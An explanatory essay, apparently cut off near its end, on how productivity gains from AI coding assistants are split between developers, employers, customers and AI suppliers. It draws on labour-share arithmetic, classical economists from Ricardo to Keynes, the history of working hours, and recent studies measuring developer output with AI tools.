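# Who gets the productivity gains from AI coding assistants: workers, employers and the case for redistribution

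## What does it mean for a productivity gain to go to workers or to employers?

An AI coding assistant is a tool that uses a large language model to help people write software. The first widely available ones were autocomplete tools, which suggest the next line or function as the developer types. GitHub, where many developers store and share code, previewed its Copilot in June 2021 and made it generally available a year later. Since early 2025, developers have also had coding agents, which carry out whole tasks such as adding a feature or fixing a bug. Some work alongside the developer. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, searches and edits files, runs the tests and tries again while the developer watches and approves. Others work alone, such as the agent described in GitHub's *Copilot coding agent is now generally available* (2025), which works in the background on a task the developer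 assigns, opens a draft pull request (a set of code changes that people review before it joins the shared code) and then requests a review.

The two sorts of agent have become harder to tell apart. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, point out that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way, depending on how big the task is and how closely the developer supervises. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, instead distinguish only between tools that propose text, which the developer must read, place and run, and tools that operate the computer themselves.

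AI coding assistants are all meant to help developers produce more software per hour. Who gets the value of that extra software is a separate question, and stating it precisely takes some accounting.

### Productivity, value added and the labour share

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook defines labour productivity as real output per hour, which is what a firm or country produces, adjusted for price changes, divided by the hours people worked to produce it. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) states that longer hours do not raise it. Many developers are on salary and nobody records their hours, so researchers have to measure output per worker, which mixes efficiency with effort. If output per developer rises by 25% while the working week goes from 40 hours to 44, output per hour rises by only 13.6%.

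Value added is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms, including energy, materials and services. An AI subscription is a purchased service, so its cost is subtracted too. The firm pays its staff and owners from what remains.

The labour share is the part that goes to staff:

labour share = total compensation ÷ value added

Compensation here includes wages and benefits for everyone on the payroll. The rest of value added goes to capital. As the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share* notes, not all of that is profit in the everyday sense, because some of it replaces worn-out equipment. Below, "gains to capital" means the part of any extra income that goes to the owners of firms and other assets, not "capital gains" in the tax-law sense.

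### Where a gain can go

Workers can receive a gain in output per hour as higher pay or as fewer hours for the same pay. The firm's owners can keep it as profit, customers can get it through lower prices, and the company that sells the AI can collect it through subscription or usage fees. In practice, the gain is nearly always split between several of these.

Much of the gain from earlier advances in computing went to customers. US consumer prices for information technology fell by 92.9% between 1988 and the early 2020s, according to *How AI-powered software development may affect labor markets*, a paper from the Brookings think tank. Workers gained something too. From 1999 to 2021, the number of people in computer and mathematical jobs grew by 77.7%, and their median pay rose by 15.4% after inflation, or less than 0.7% a year.

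### Ten developers and one assistant

Suppose a software firm's only staff are ten developers, who each cost $150,000 a year and work a 40-hour week. The firm buys nothing from other firms, so its sales and its value added are both $2.5 million a year. Pay comes to $1.5 million, a labour share of 60%, and the owners keep the other $1 million, which for simplicity all counts as profit. Now the firm buys a coding assistant for $100,000 a year, and its developers produce 25% more software per hour.

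If staff, hours, pay and prices all stay the same, and customers buy the extra software, sales rise by $625,000 to $3.125 million. The AI supplier takes $100,000 of that, leaving value added of $3.025 million. Profit rises by $525,000 and the labour share falls to 49.6%, although no developer is paid less. Employers agree salaries in advance, so the gain goes to the owners by default until somebody renegotiates pay. Similarly, on their reading of history, the National Academies think the benefits of AI in general are unlikely to spread widely unless institutions and policies change.

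To keep the labour share at 60%, the firm would have to raise pay as fast as value added, by 21%, to $181,500 per developer. (Value added grows by 21% rather than 25% because of the AI bill.) Profit would also grow by 21%, so even with a constant labour share the owners would get $210,000 of the gain, and the developers $315,000. To give the developers everything left after the AI bill, the firm would have to raise their pay by 35%, and the labour share would rise to 66.9%.

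The developers could take the gain as time off. At the new rate, ten people produce the old amount of software in 32 hours a week. If their salaries do not change, their hourly pay rises by 25%. But sales would then return to $2.5 million, and somebody would have to pay the AI bill. Profit falls to $900,000 if the owners pay it. If the developers pay it, each of them gives up $10,000 a year in exchange for an extra day off every week.

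Eight developers working full weeks could also produce the old amount. The firm then saves $300,000 in wages, pays $100,000 of that to the AI supplier and keeps $200,000. The labour share is 50%.

Finally, the firm could cut its prices by 20%. If customers then buy all of the extra software, they get the whole gain, because they spend the same $2.5 million on software that would have cost them $3.125 million before. The owners are $100,000 worse off because they still have to pay the AI bill. No owner would choose this, but competition from rivals with the same assistant may push prices down most of that distance. With a cut of 16.8% instead, the firm could cover the AI bill and leave pay and profit unchanged.

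| What the firm does | Sales | Value added | Total pay | Profit | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no assistant | $2,500,000 | $2,500,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,000,000 | 60.0% |
| Keeps staff, pay and prices as they were | $3,125,000 | $3,025,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,525,000 | 49.6% |
| Raises pay by 21% | $3,125,000 | $3,025,000 | $1,815,000 | $1,210,000 | 60.0% |
| Moves to a 32-hour week on full pay | $2,500,000 | $2,400,000 | $1,500,000 | $900,000 | 62.5% |
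| Keeps eight developers | $2,500,000 | $2,400,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | 50.0% |
| Cuts prices by 20% | $2,500,000 | $2,400,000 | $1,500,000 | $900,000 | 62.5% |

The accounts for the 32-hour week and the price cut are identical, but the shorter week gives the developers a day off, while the price cut benefits them only insofar as they buy software. Likewise, the labour share ends up at about 50% whether the firm keeps all ten developers on their old pay or dismisses two of them. Assessing how workers have fared therefore also requires data on pay, hours and headcount.

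The AI supplier's fee is $100,000 in every case, which is 16% of the extra output at the old prices. The fee could rise, and at $62,500 per developer the supplier would take the entire gain. The supplier uses its revenue to pay its own staff, its owners and the firms that provide its computing power, so the question of how the gain is split between workers and employers applies to the supplier too.

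The example also makes the strong assumption that the extra 25% is software customers pay for. Demirer and colleagues estimate that, with the full range of tools, developers' commits (saved bundles of code changes) rose by 180% but their releases by only 30%. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) also finds that gains in coding only partly carry over to software output. If none of the extra code reached a customer, the ten-developer firm would have no gain to share and would still have a $100,000 bill to pay.

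### Why the labour share can fall while pay rises

Dividing both halves of the labour-share formula by hours worked gives hourly pay over value added per hour. The share therefore falls whenever hourly pay grows more slowly than value added per hour, even if pay rises. If the ten-developer firm gives everyone a 10% raise after buying the assistant, each developer gains $15,000 a year, the owners together gain $375,000, and the labour share falls from 60% to 54.5%.

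The same thing is happening in the American economy as a whole. In the third quarter of 2026, the labour share outside farming was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the year, hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation, while productivity rose by 2.1%. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, an overview from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives a theoretical reason to expect automation to reduce labour's share. When machines take over tasks, labour's share of output always falls, but wages can rise or fall, depending on whether the loss of those tasks outweighs the extra demand for labour that higher productivity brings.

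The workers' share of a gain can fall without leaving workers worse off, but people who argue about AI and pay often treat the two as the same. A developer worried about paying the rent will look at real pay, while someone worried about the balance of wealth and power between employees and owners has reason to look at the share, even in years when everybody gets a raise.

Comparing pay with productivity can also mislead because statisticians usually adjust them for different prices. They adjust pay for consumer prices, since that is what workers spend it on, but they adjust output for the prices of whatever the industry sells. When an industry's products get cheaper, productivity can therefore rise much more than pay without the owners keeping the difference. With the 20% price cut, for example, output per hour is up by 25%, but pay is flat and profit is down.

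*Understanding the labor productivity and compensation gap* (Brill, Holman and colleagues, 2017) compares productivity and pay growth in 183 American industries between 1987 and 2015. Productivity grew faster than pay in 83% of them. In the typical industry, falling relative prices and a falling labour share each contributed about 0.6 percentage points a year to the gap. In the industries with the fastest productivity growth, most of them in information technology, falling relative prices accounted for most of the gap.

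The labour share in software publishing nevertheless fell by 23 percentage points over the period, one of the steepest falls in the information sector. Brill and colleagues divide pay by a total that still includes most purchases from other firms, so their figure is not comparable with the 60% in the example, and part of the fall may reflect work that publishers bought in. Still, labour's share of software income dropped substantially well before coding assistants existed.

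### Which workers?

If the firm that keeps eight developers raises their pay by 20%, to $180,000, total pay is $1.44 million. Value added is $2.4 million, so the labour share is 60%. That is the same share as before the assistant arrived, even though eight people have had a raise and two have lost their jobs.

People whom a firm never hires are harder to count than people who lose a job, because most of them don't appear in any records. Suppose a firm has ten developers and demand for its software grows by 20%. Without the assistant it would have needed twelve developers, but with it the existing ten can do the work with time to spare. Nobody leaves and nobody's pay falls, so a survey of the firm's staff would show no losses. The two people the firm would otherwise have hired have lost out on jobs, quite possibly without knowing that those jobs would have existed.

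"Workers" can also mean everyone the firm employs, which at most software firms includes salespeople, support staff and managers as well as developers. Developers' pay gains may come partly at the expense of these colleagues. The labour share does not show this, because it counts a chief executive's salary and a receptionist's wage alike, a limitation the Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges. The gains also look uneven among developers. Srinivasa Desikan (2026) argues in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, that those who benefit from the tools tend to be senior and to come from the Global North.

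Some workers are also owners. A developer who holds company stock gets a little of whatever the firm keeps as profit, and an engineer with a large enough holding might gain more from a year of frozen salaries than from a raise. A junior colleague with no stock, or someone the firm has just let go, gets none of that profit.

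## Does automation save labour only if the gains to capital are redistributed?

There is an old argument that automation does nothing for workers by itself. It runs as follows:

1. A machine cuts the amount of labour that goes into each unit of output.
2. The machine's owner decides whether this means less work or more output.
3. Competition pushes the owner towards more output, or towards the same output with fewer staff.
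4. So workers gain free time or income only if they get part of the owner's gain.

Some software developers make the same argument about their own work. They ask what share of the gains they will receive if their employer expects coding assistants to make them 20% or 50% more productive. Pessimists think that producing more code will not earn anyone a raise, and that wages are more likely to fall as firms try to get more out of fewer people.

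With a coding assistant, the AI supplier and the employer share the role of "owner". The supplier owns the model, while the employer rents it and decides how to use the time it saves.

Step 4 also leaves open how workers get their share. Redistribution here means moving income or ownership through taxes, transfers or public funds after the market has set pay and profit. A union that wins a shorter week on full pay gets workers a share of the gain without redistribution in this sense. Someone could therefore accept all four steps and still deny that workers need the government to redistribute anything.

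### Three meanings of "saving labour"

People sometimes use "saving labour" to mean only that each unit of output takes less labour. A coding assistant that raises output per hour by 25% cuts the time per unit by 20%, so it saves labour in this sense whether or not the gains to capital are redistributed.

They may instead mean that people work fewer hours in total. Steps 2 and 3 are reasons to doubt this, since an owner who chooses more output keeps everybody as busy as before. But total hours can fall even if the gains aren't shared. If the ten-developer firm in the earlier example keeps only eight of its staff, total hours fall by 20% and two people lose their income.

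Most people hope to toil less without losing income. Anyone who works less and lives as well as before must be getting more for each hour of work, through higher pay or lower prices, or getting money from elsewhere, such as transfers or assets. If "part of the owner's gain" covers all of these, step 4 is close to true by definition. If it means only taxes and transfers, step 4 is a historical claim that could easily be false.

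### Ricardo's machine and the weavers

In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, the economist David Ricardo explains that he used to think machinery was good for everybody. He reasoned that if the same workers could make four times as many stockings, but people wanted only twice as many, some stocking makers would lose their jobs. Their employers would still have the capital that had paid them, and would use it to hire people to make something else. Meanwhile everyone's wages would buy more stockings.

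Ricardo withdrew this view, as far as it concerned workers, in a chapter he added in 1821. His example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools. The other £13,000 is in food and necessities, which support his workers for a year. They produce necessities worth £15,000, so he replaces what he spent and has £2,000 of profit to consume. One year, he has half of the workers build a machine instead. By the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. He consumes his usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 to pay workers the following year. His capital is still £20,000 and, if the machine is good enough, his profit is still £2,000, but the fund for wages has fallen by 58%.

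The capitalist has no reason to mind if machinery harms workers. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that it often does "is not founded on prejudice and error".

Ricardo's example assumes that employers pay wages out of a stock of goods they already hold, and the harm comes from diverting half the workers to build a machine for a year. A firm that subscribes to a coding assistant doesn't have to divert its developers in this way. Ricardo also expected the harm to fade, because cheaper goods would let capitalists save more and eventually hire more. He opposed discouraging machinery because he thought capital would move abroad, along with all the jobs it supported. He did not propose redistribution, but he observed that workers have an interest in how other people's income is spent. A landlord who keeps servants, or a £500 tax that pays for soldiers, creates more demand for labour than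 a landlord who buys furniture.

J. R. McCulloch, another economist, replied in 1830 that machinery sometimes forces workers to change jobs but most commonly increases the demand for labour.

The experience of cotton weavers in this period gives some support to both men's views. Spinning was mechanised first, and hand weavers benefited from cheap yarn. After the power loom arrived, their wages and working conditions deteriorated (MIT Stone Center, 2026). According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, although cotton textiles had become one of the largest sectors of the British economy. Developers who check and assemble what a coding agent writes may now benefit as hand weavers did from cheap yarn, but how long that lasts depends on whether agents learn to do the checking and assembling too.

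Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that automation can raise wages only if it comes with new tasks that make workers more productive or with enough extra hiring in sectors that complement the automated one. They add that wages are unlikely to rise when workers cannot push for a share of the gain, but none of these conditions is a tax or a transfer.

### Why machines did not shorten the working day

In 1848 John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, doubted that all the inventions made so far had "lightened the day's toil of any human being". He said they had let a larger population live the same life of drudgery and more manufacturers make fortunes. Mill is often read alongside the argument above, but he thought population growth used up the gains. He wanted a better distribution of wealth, including a cap on how much anybody could inherit, but he said redistribution could not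 permanently improve the condition of the poor unless people also had fewer children.

Karl Marx quotes Mill's remark in *Capital Volume One* and answers that capitalists use machinery to make goods more cheaply, not to lighten toil. He argues that they want cheaper goods in order to shorten the part of the day in which workers earn their own keep and lengthen the part in which they work for the employer.

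Marx then gives reasons why an owner with a new machine would want a longer working day. A machine that lasts 15 years at eight hours a day can do the same total work in seven and a half years at 16 hours a day, so the owner gets his money back in half the time. He also runs less risk that a better or cheaper machine will appear before then. While few of his rivals have the machine, every hour it runs brings in exceptional profit. Workers displaced by machines are also looking for jobs, which makes it harder for those still employed to refuse long hours.

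Only part of this applies to software. A firm that pays for AI by usage loses nothing when the assistant sits idle overnight, so it has little reason to make developers work longer just to keep the assistant in use. But an early adopter of coding agents wants to make the most of a head start as much as a mill owner did.

Marx adds that when Parliament limited the working day, mill owners ran the machines faster and gave each worker more of them to mind. But one of his cases is awkward for the argument that workers benefit only through redistribution. In April 1844 Robert Gardner cut the day at his two large factories in Preston from twelve hours to eleven. About a year later, the factories were producing the same amount at the same cost, and the workers were earning as much as before, without any help from the tax system. Marx attributes the result to harder work. In the weaving department,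 where working conditions had not changed, people worked more steadily, so it is less clear that their total effort fell along with their hours.

### Pins and the fifteen-hour week

Bertrand Russell (1932), in *In Praise of Idleness*, imagines workers who make as many pins as the world needs by working eight hours a day. An invention then lets them make twice as many in the same time. Pins are already so cheap that a lower price would hardly sell any more. In a sensible world, Russell thinks, everyone in the trade would now work four hours and everything else would go on as before. In the actual world they still work eight, there are too many pins, some employers go bankrupt and half of the workers lose their jobs. The total amount of leisure is the same in both cases, but in the second it comes as unemployment.

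Russell doesn't explain why employers fail to do the sensible thing, but a hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a pin factory employs 100 people at £1 a day each, spends £20 a day on wire and sells its pins for £150 a day, leaving the owner a profit of £30. After the invention, he could send everybody home at midday on full pay and still make £30, or he could dismiss 50 people and make £80.

Even an owner who prefers the first option may be unable to stick to it. Rivals who have dismissed half their staff can sell the same quantity of pins for £100 and still make £30 a day. At that price, the owner with 100 people on full pay loses £20 a day. He can keep the four-hour day and stay in business by halving everyone's daily pay, but then the free time comes at his workers' expense. Four hours on full pay will last only if something binds all the pin makers, such as a trade-wide agreement on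 hours and pay.

Step 3 holds up well in this example, but it undermines step 4. When the price of the pins falls from £150 to £100, the people who buy them save £50 a day, the same amount the 50 dismissed workers used to earn. The owner is back to a profit of £30. The competition that stopped him from shortening the day has also passed his gain to his customers, so there is no gain to capital left to redistribute.

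John Maynard Keynes was more optimistic. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he described "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to economise on labour faster than they find new uses for it, as a temporary phase. He predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the most advanced countries would be four to eight times as high. People would then have met their basic needs and would share out the remaining work, perhaps in three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week. Keynes did not make these predictions conditional on redistribution. He assumed that larger and larger groups of people would become free of economic necessity, until almost everyone was.

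### What happened to working hours

By the time Keynes wrote, the working year had been shrinking for decades. Huberman and Minns (2005) compiled figures for 14 countries in *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds*.

| Annual hours per worker | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 2000 | Change, 1870–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 2,112 | 1,653 | −40% |
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 2,008 | 1,878 | −39% |
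| France | 3,168 | 2,933 | 2,198 | 2,045 | 1,443 | −54% |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 2,372 | 1,463 | −55% |
| Netherlands | 3,274 | 2,942 | 2,233 | 2,156 | 1,352 | −59% |
| Average of 14 countries | 3,131 | 2,750 | 2,230 | 2,132 | 1,627 | −48% |

The figures up to 1929 are for full-time production workers, while those from 1950 cover all workers, including part-timers, so the table somewhat overstates the fall. For Denmark in 2000, the two methods give results 161 hours apart, which is small compared with the average fall of 1,504 hours.

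People became richer even as they worked fewer hours. *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world's output per hour is now about 24 times what it was in 1800, and its output per person about 15 times. If hours had not fallen, output per person would also have risen about 24-fold. People therefore took more than a third of their potential output as time off.

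Redistribution cannot explain much of the early fall in working hours. A quarter of the average fall had happened by 1913, before modern welfare states existed, and 60% by 1929. Andreescu and colleagues reject the theory that high taxes discourage Europeans from working as much for a similar reason, because hours in Europe began to fall long before modern taxation.

Higher wages explain some of the fall in working hours, because people who earn more per hour can afford to work less. In Huberman and Minns's data for 1870 to 1900, a 10% higher wage went with a working week about 1% shorter, or roughly 35 minutes. At that rate, even a tenfold rise in real wages would have cut the average week only from 64 hours in 1870 to about 50, but by 2000 it was about 38. The extrapolation from 30 years of data to 130 is rough, but it suggests that nearly half of the fall had other causes.

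Votes and unions are the main candidate explanations for shorter working hours. Huberman and Minns find no effect of union membership before 1913, when few workers belonged to unions, but they find shorter hours where more men voted. They estimate that if turnout in the Netherlands in 1880 had been 65%, as in France, rather than 20%, the Dutch would have worked about two hours less a week, though this estimate is statistically weak. Hours fell fastest between 1913 and 1929, when the average week went from 57 hours to 48. In those years more countries adopted universal suffrage, European unions grew, and the new International Labour Organization promoted the eight-hour day as a common standard. From 1970 onwards, stronger unions were associated with shorter weeks.

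Laws mattered less in North America, where shorter hours seem to have come mostly from bargains between workers and employers competing for labour. American hours still fell by a quarter between 1870 and 1929.

Andreescu and colleagues put more weight on workers' power than Huberman and Minns do. Across countries and years, they find that working hours fall by about 0.15% for every 1% rise in output per hour, and they call this relationship "political" because it has depended so much on how well workers could organise. In European manufacturing, hours rose between the 1770s and the 1830s, even as factories became more productive, because workers were too weak to resist. The main reduction came between 1860 and 1980, when labour movements were at their strongest. The link between productivity and hours has been weaker since then. Americans, for example, worked slightly longer hours in 2000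 than in 1980.

Their figure also suggests why Keynes was wrong about the 15-hour week. If hours fell at that rate while people became eight times richer, the 47-hour British week of 1929 would shrink only to about 33 hours.

Nobody seems to have measured separately how much falling prices contributed. Huberman and Minns adjust wages for prices before making their estimates, so higher pay and lower prices look the same in their results.

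Historically, it is false that automation saves labour only if the gains to capital are redistributed. Workers got shorter hours and higher incomes together, mostly through higher real wages, collective bargaining and limits on hours. A defender of the argument could reply that a union or an hours law takes money from the owner just as a tax does. I think that is fair, but it changes the argument to one that workers gain when they have the power to insist on it, which is much easier to defend and gives no special role to taxes.

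### The case that cheaper goods are enough

Some people think workers don't need that power either. *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor*, published in August 2026 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, replies to three MIT economists who want policy to favour AI that makes workers' skills more valuable. It argues that much of the growth in living standards has always come from doing old tasks with less labour. If fewer people can make the same things, the rest can make something else, and total income per person rises. Customers who pay less for a taxi ride spend the savings on other goods and services, which also employ people. ITIF adds that many of the jobs that disappear are ones few people enjoy, and that a country that suppresses such technology will lose investment and jobs to countries that don't, as Ricardo also warned.

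The most careful version of this case is in AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026). In the 18th century, 80% to 90% of American workers farmed. Now fewer than 2% do, and real income per worker is about 25 times as high. The makers of farm machinery did not get most of the money, because machines that do a task very well make its product cheap. Corn now sells for about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, processing, packaging and shops, where people still do much of the work. As automated goods become cheaper, a larger share of spending goes to work that has not been automated. If AI could write code at almost no cost, software would be cheap, AI would take only a small share of national income, and people doing the remaining work would get a larger share.

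On this view, workers should hope that AI is far better than they are at the tasks it takes over. An AI that is only slightly cheaper than a person still replaces that person, but prices hardly fall, and the money once paid in wages goes to the AI's owner. The ten-developer firm would be in this position if its AI supplier's fee equalled the whole gain.

ITIF supports its claim that displaced workers recover with figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Among workers who had lost a job they had held for at least three years, about 66% were working again, as were 74.5% of those aged 25 to 54. A majority of those with new full-time jobs earned at least as much as before. These figures show that losing a job rarely ends a working life, but not that most displaced workers got their old income back. If the majority was narrow, only about a third of all the workers in the survey had matched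 their former pay, and the rest had taken a pay cut, gone part-time or not found work.

ITIF accepts that the transition hurts people and wants better training to help them. But a transition can last most of a career, as it did for the cotton weavers. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative reports that automation since 1980 has lowered the real wages of the workers it affected. Cheaper goods do little to make up for these losses. A developer who loses a $150,000 salary because of coding agents will save perhaps a few hundred dollars a year on software. The people who benefit most from cheap software buy a lot of it and still have their jobs. Total income can rise by more than enough to compensate everyone who loses, even if nobody compensates them.

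Speed also matters. AI Frontiers cites the Captain Swing riots of 1830, when English farm labourers destroyed the threshing machines that had taken away their winter work. Districts with plenty of other jobs had few or no riots.

Who owns the machines matters more as fewer tasks are left for people. The optimistic case depends on machines doing some work badly, so that people can still earn wages by doing it. If machines could do everything, AI Frontiers concedes, their owners would receive nearly all of the income, and political systems would have to decide how to distribute it. Ordinary living standards might still rise, because goods could be so cheap that an hour of poorly paid work would buy many of them. But anyone who wanted more than a tiny share of total income would need to own some of the machines or receive transfers from those who did. In that economy, which AI Frontiers thinks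 is still far off, it would be nearly true that automation saves labour only if the gains to capital are redistributed.

### Is there a fixed amount of work?

Economists often dismiss worries about automation as the "lump-of-labour fallacy", the mistaken assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so whatever a machine does leaves less for people. The amount of work depends on what people want and can afford. In the pin example, the 50 dismissed workers lose £50 a day in wages, but pin buyers have an extra £50 a day to spend. If they spend it on chairs, for example, chair makers will need more staff.

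The four steps don't rely on this assumption. They concern what one owner will do with one machine, and an owner can have good reasons to dismiss people whether or not there are jobs for them elsewhere. The classic authors also mostly avoid the mistake. Russell opens his essay by rejecting the idea that taking a job deprives someone else of a living, since people spend what they earn and so employ others. Marx gives an example in which machinery cuts a business's workforce from 300 to 100, and the business then grows to four times its original size and employs 400. He doubted that new industries would provide many jobs, but he checked the employment figures. In 1861, gas, telegraphs, photography, steam navigation and railways together employed only 94,145 people in England and Wales, compared with more than 1.2 million servants.

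Russell comes closest to the fallacy when he generalises from pins to the whole economy and recommends a four-hour day for everybody. Having enough pins doesn't mean the world has enough of everything. His proposal makes sense only if people value the time more than the extra goods.

The developers' version, that firms will get the same software from fewer people, is at more risk of being wrong because it depends on customers not wanting much more software when it gets cheaper. That can be a reasonable assumption for a single product. Ricardo's stocking makers lost their jobs because demand only doubled when output quadrupled, and most farm work disappeared because people can eat only so much. It is an empirical question whether software is more like food or like something people keep finding new uses for.

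Pointing out the fallacy also helps the optimists less than they tend to suppose, because it shows that displaced workers can find other work, but not that the new work will pay as well. If they all find new full-time jobs, the economy produces more, but people work as many hours as before, so automation has saved no labour in total. Whether anyone then works less depends, as it did after 1870, on whether workers can turn higher incomes into shorter hours.

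## How much more software do developers produce with AI assistants?

Coding assistants let developers produce more, but the size of the gain depends mostly on what researchers measure. Findings range from a 19% increase in the time a task takes to a 180% increase in commits. In two large studies from 2026, finished work rose by about 14% and 30%, in each case less than a third of the increase in code.

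### The first trials

The earliest experiments tested autocomplete tools, and *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises two of them. In the first, Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a web server in JavaScript and let a randomly chosen group use GitHub Copilot. Those with Copilot took 55.8% less time, so they did more than twice as much per hour. But a web server is a common, self-contained exercise, whereas most paid development involves changing code that other people wrote.

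Cui and colleagues ran experiments at three companies, with 4,867 developers doing their ordinary work. Developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced ones gained most. The gain also varied by employer. Access to Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft, but only by 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

### Slower with AI, but unwilling to work without it

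By contrast, a trial run by the research organisation METR in the first half of 2025 found that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (METR, 2026). The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on their own mature projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) points out that the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%. It adds that the trial's result is hard to generalise because the trial was small and the tasks varied a lot.

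METR started a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were using coding agents. Its 57 participants worked on more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new participants, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the second trial alone can't rule out that AI made no difference. In output per hour, the second trial's estimates are equivalent to a 22% increase for the returning participants and a 4% increase for the new ones, compared with a 16% decrease in the first trial.

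METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Participants had to do about half of their tasks without it, and a growing share of developers said they wouldn't do that, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some of their tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

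Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save one hour on each of the first eight and eight hours on each of the last two, cutting the total from 100 hours to 76, or by 24%. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks to a trial, the measured saving will be 10%. The trial will also understate the saving if the people AI helps most decline to take part.

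Some participants also left tasks unfinished that they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest ones, working without AI will have looked faster than it was. Other problems could bias the result either way. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took, and some said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably put some people off. It considers the results very weak evidence of how much faster developers have become.

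The refusals are not good evidence of a large speed-up either. Developers in the first trial felt faster while working more slowly, and people can like a tool for reasons other than speed. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,989 developers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot. Of those who answered, 86% were satisfied with it, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. Nearly 400 were very satisfied even though it saved them only about half an hour a week.

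### What 100,000 developers did after adopting AI

Demirer and colleagues avoid the problem of unwilling participants by studying developers' voluntary use of AI tools. They combine the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of who used Copilot. They work out when each developer first used a tool, then track weekly output from 11 weeks before that date to 30 weeks after it.

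Developers often pick up a new tool at the start of a busy spell, when their output would have risen anyway. So the researchers match each adopter with a developer who opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier and had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks. They go back a year because a developer who appears not to use AI in 2025 may be using it privately.

The table shows how much each kind of tool raised output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, once the initial burst of experimenting had passed. Files are the documents that make up a program, projects are the code repositories a developer contributes to, and releases are numbered versions packaged for use.

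| Tool | Lines of code | Files changed | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +51% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Agents that the developer supervises | +741% | +187% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Agents that work alone | +658% | +52% | +34% | +72% | +14% | no estimate |
| Sum | +1,628% | +290% | +179% | +148% | +53% | +30% |

The gains shrink at almost every step from left to right. Agents writing wordier code may explain part of the very large rise in lines of code, but it can't explain why commits rise so much more than releases.

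The 180% for commits and the 30% for releases are not quite comparable, because only the commit figure includes agents that work alone. These agents cannot publish a release themselves, so Demirer and colleagues have no release estimate for them. Without them, commits rise by about 145% and releases by 30%. Both totals also combine people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with people who adopted agents in 2025. Nobody has followed a single group of developers through all three stages and observed a 180% increase.

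These figures also average each developer's percentage change, so somebody who codes occasionally counts as much as somebody who codes all day. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their total commits rise by only 11%. This matters because the least active developers gained most. Among the most active quarter, who averaged 20 or more commits a week, autocomplete raised commits by 21%, supervised agents by 62% and agents working alone by 7%. These gains add up to 90%, half the headline figure. A firm's full-time developers probably resemble this group more than the average GitHub user.

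Demirer and colleagues checked whether busy spells had produced the results by applying the same method to two products that don't use AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, showed no lasting rise in commits. People who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23% more commits. Docker may make people more productive, but even if the whole 23% is an error in the method, most of the 109% gain from supervised agents remains.

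Adopters of Claude Code made 199% more commits and 29% more releases, while adopters of OpenAI's Codex made 94% more commits and almost exactly as many releases as before. The difference may reflect who chose each tool rather than how good it was. Among the earliest Claude Code users, the gain in commits jumped when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which suggests that better models mattered more than practice. The activity data end in March 2026, so later models could have larger effects.

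*Coding Beyond Your Training* (Quispe, 2026) finds that Claude Code also widened the range of developers' work. Compared with developers who had not yet adopted it, 5,838 adopters on average made 41 more commits a month, contributed to 1.5 more repositories and used 0.83 more programming languages.

### Why so little of the extra code becomes releases

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which software is produced in stages. At each stage, people combine the previous stage's output with new work, such as checking, fitting the pieces together or deciding what to build. How much of a gain passes through depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity because a café short of butter can use margarine, while coffee and cups have an elasticity close to zero because brewing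 more coffee can't make up for a shortage of cups.

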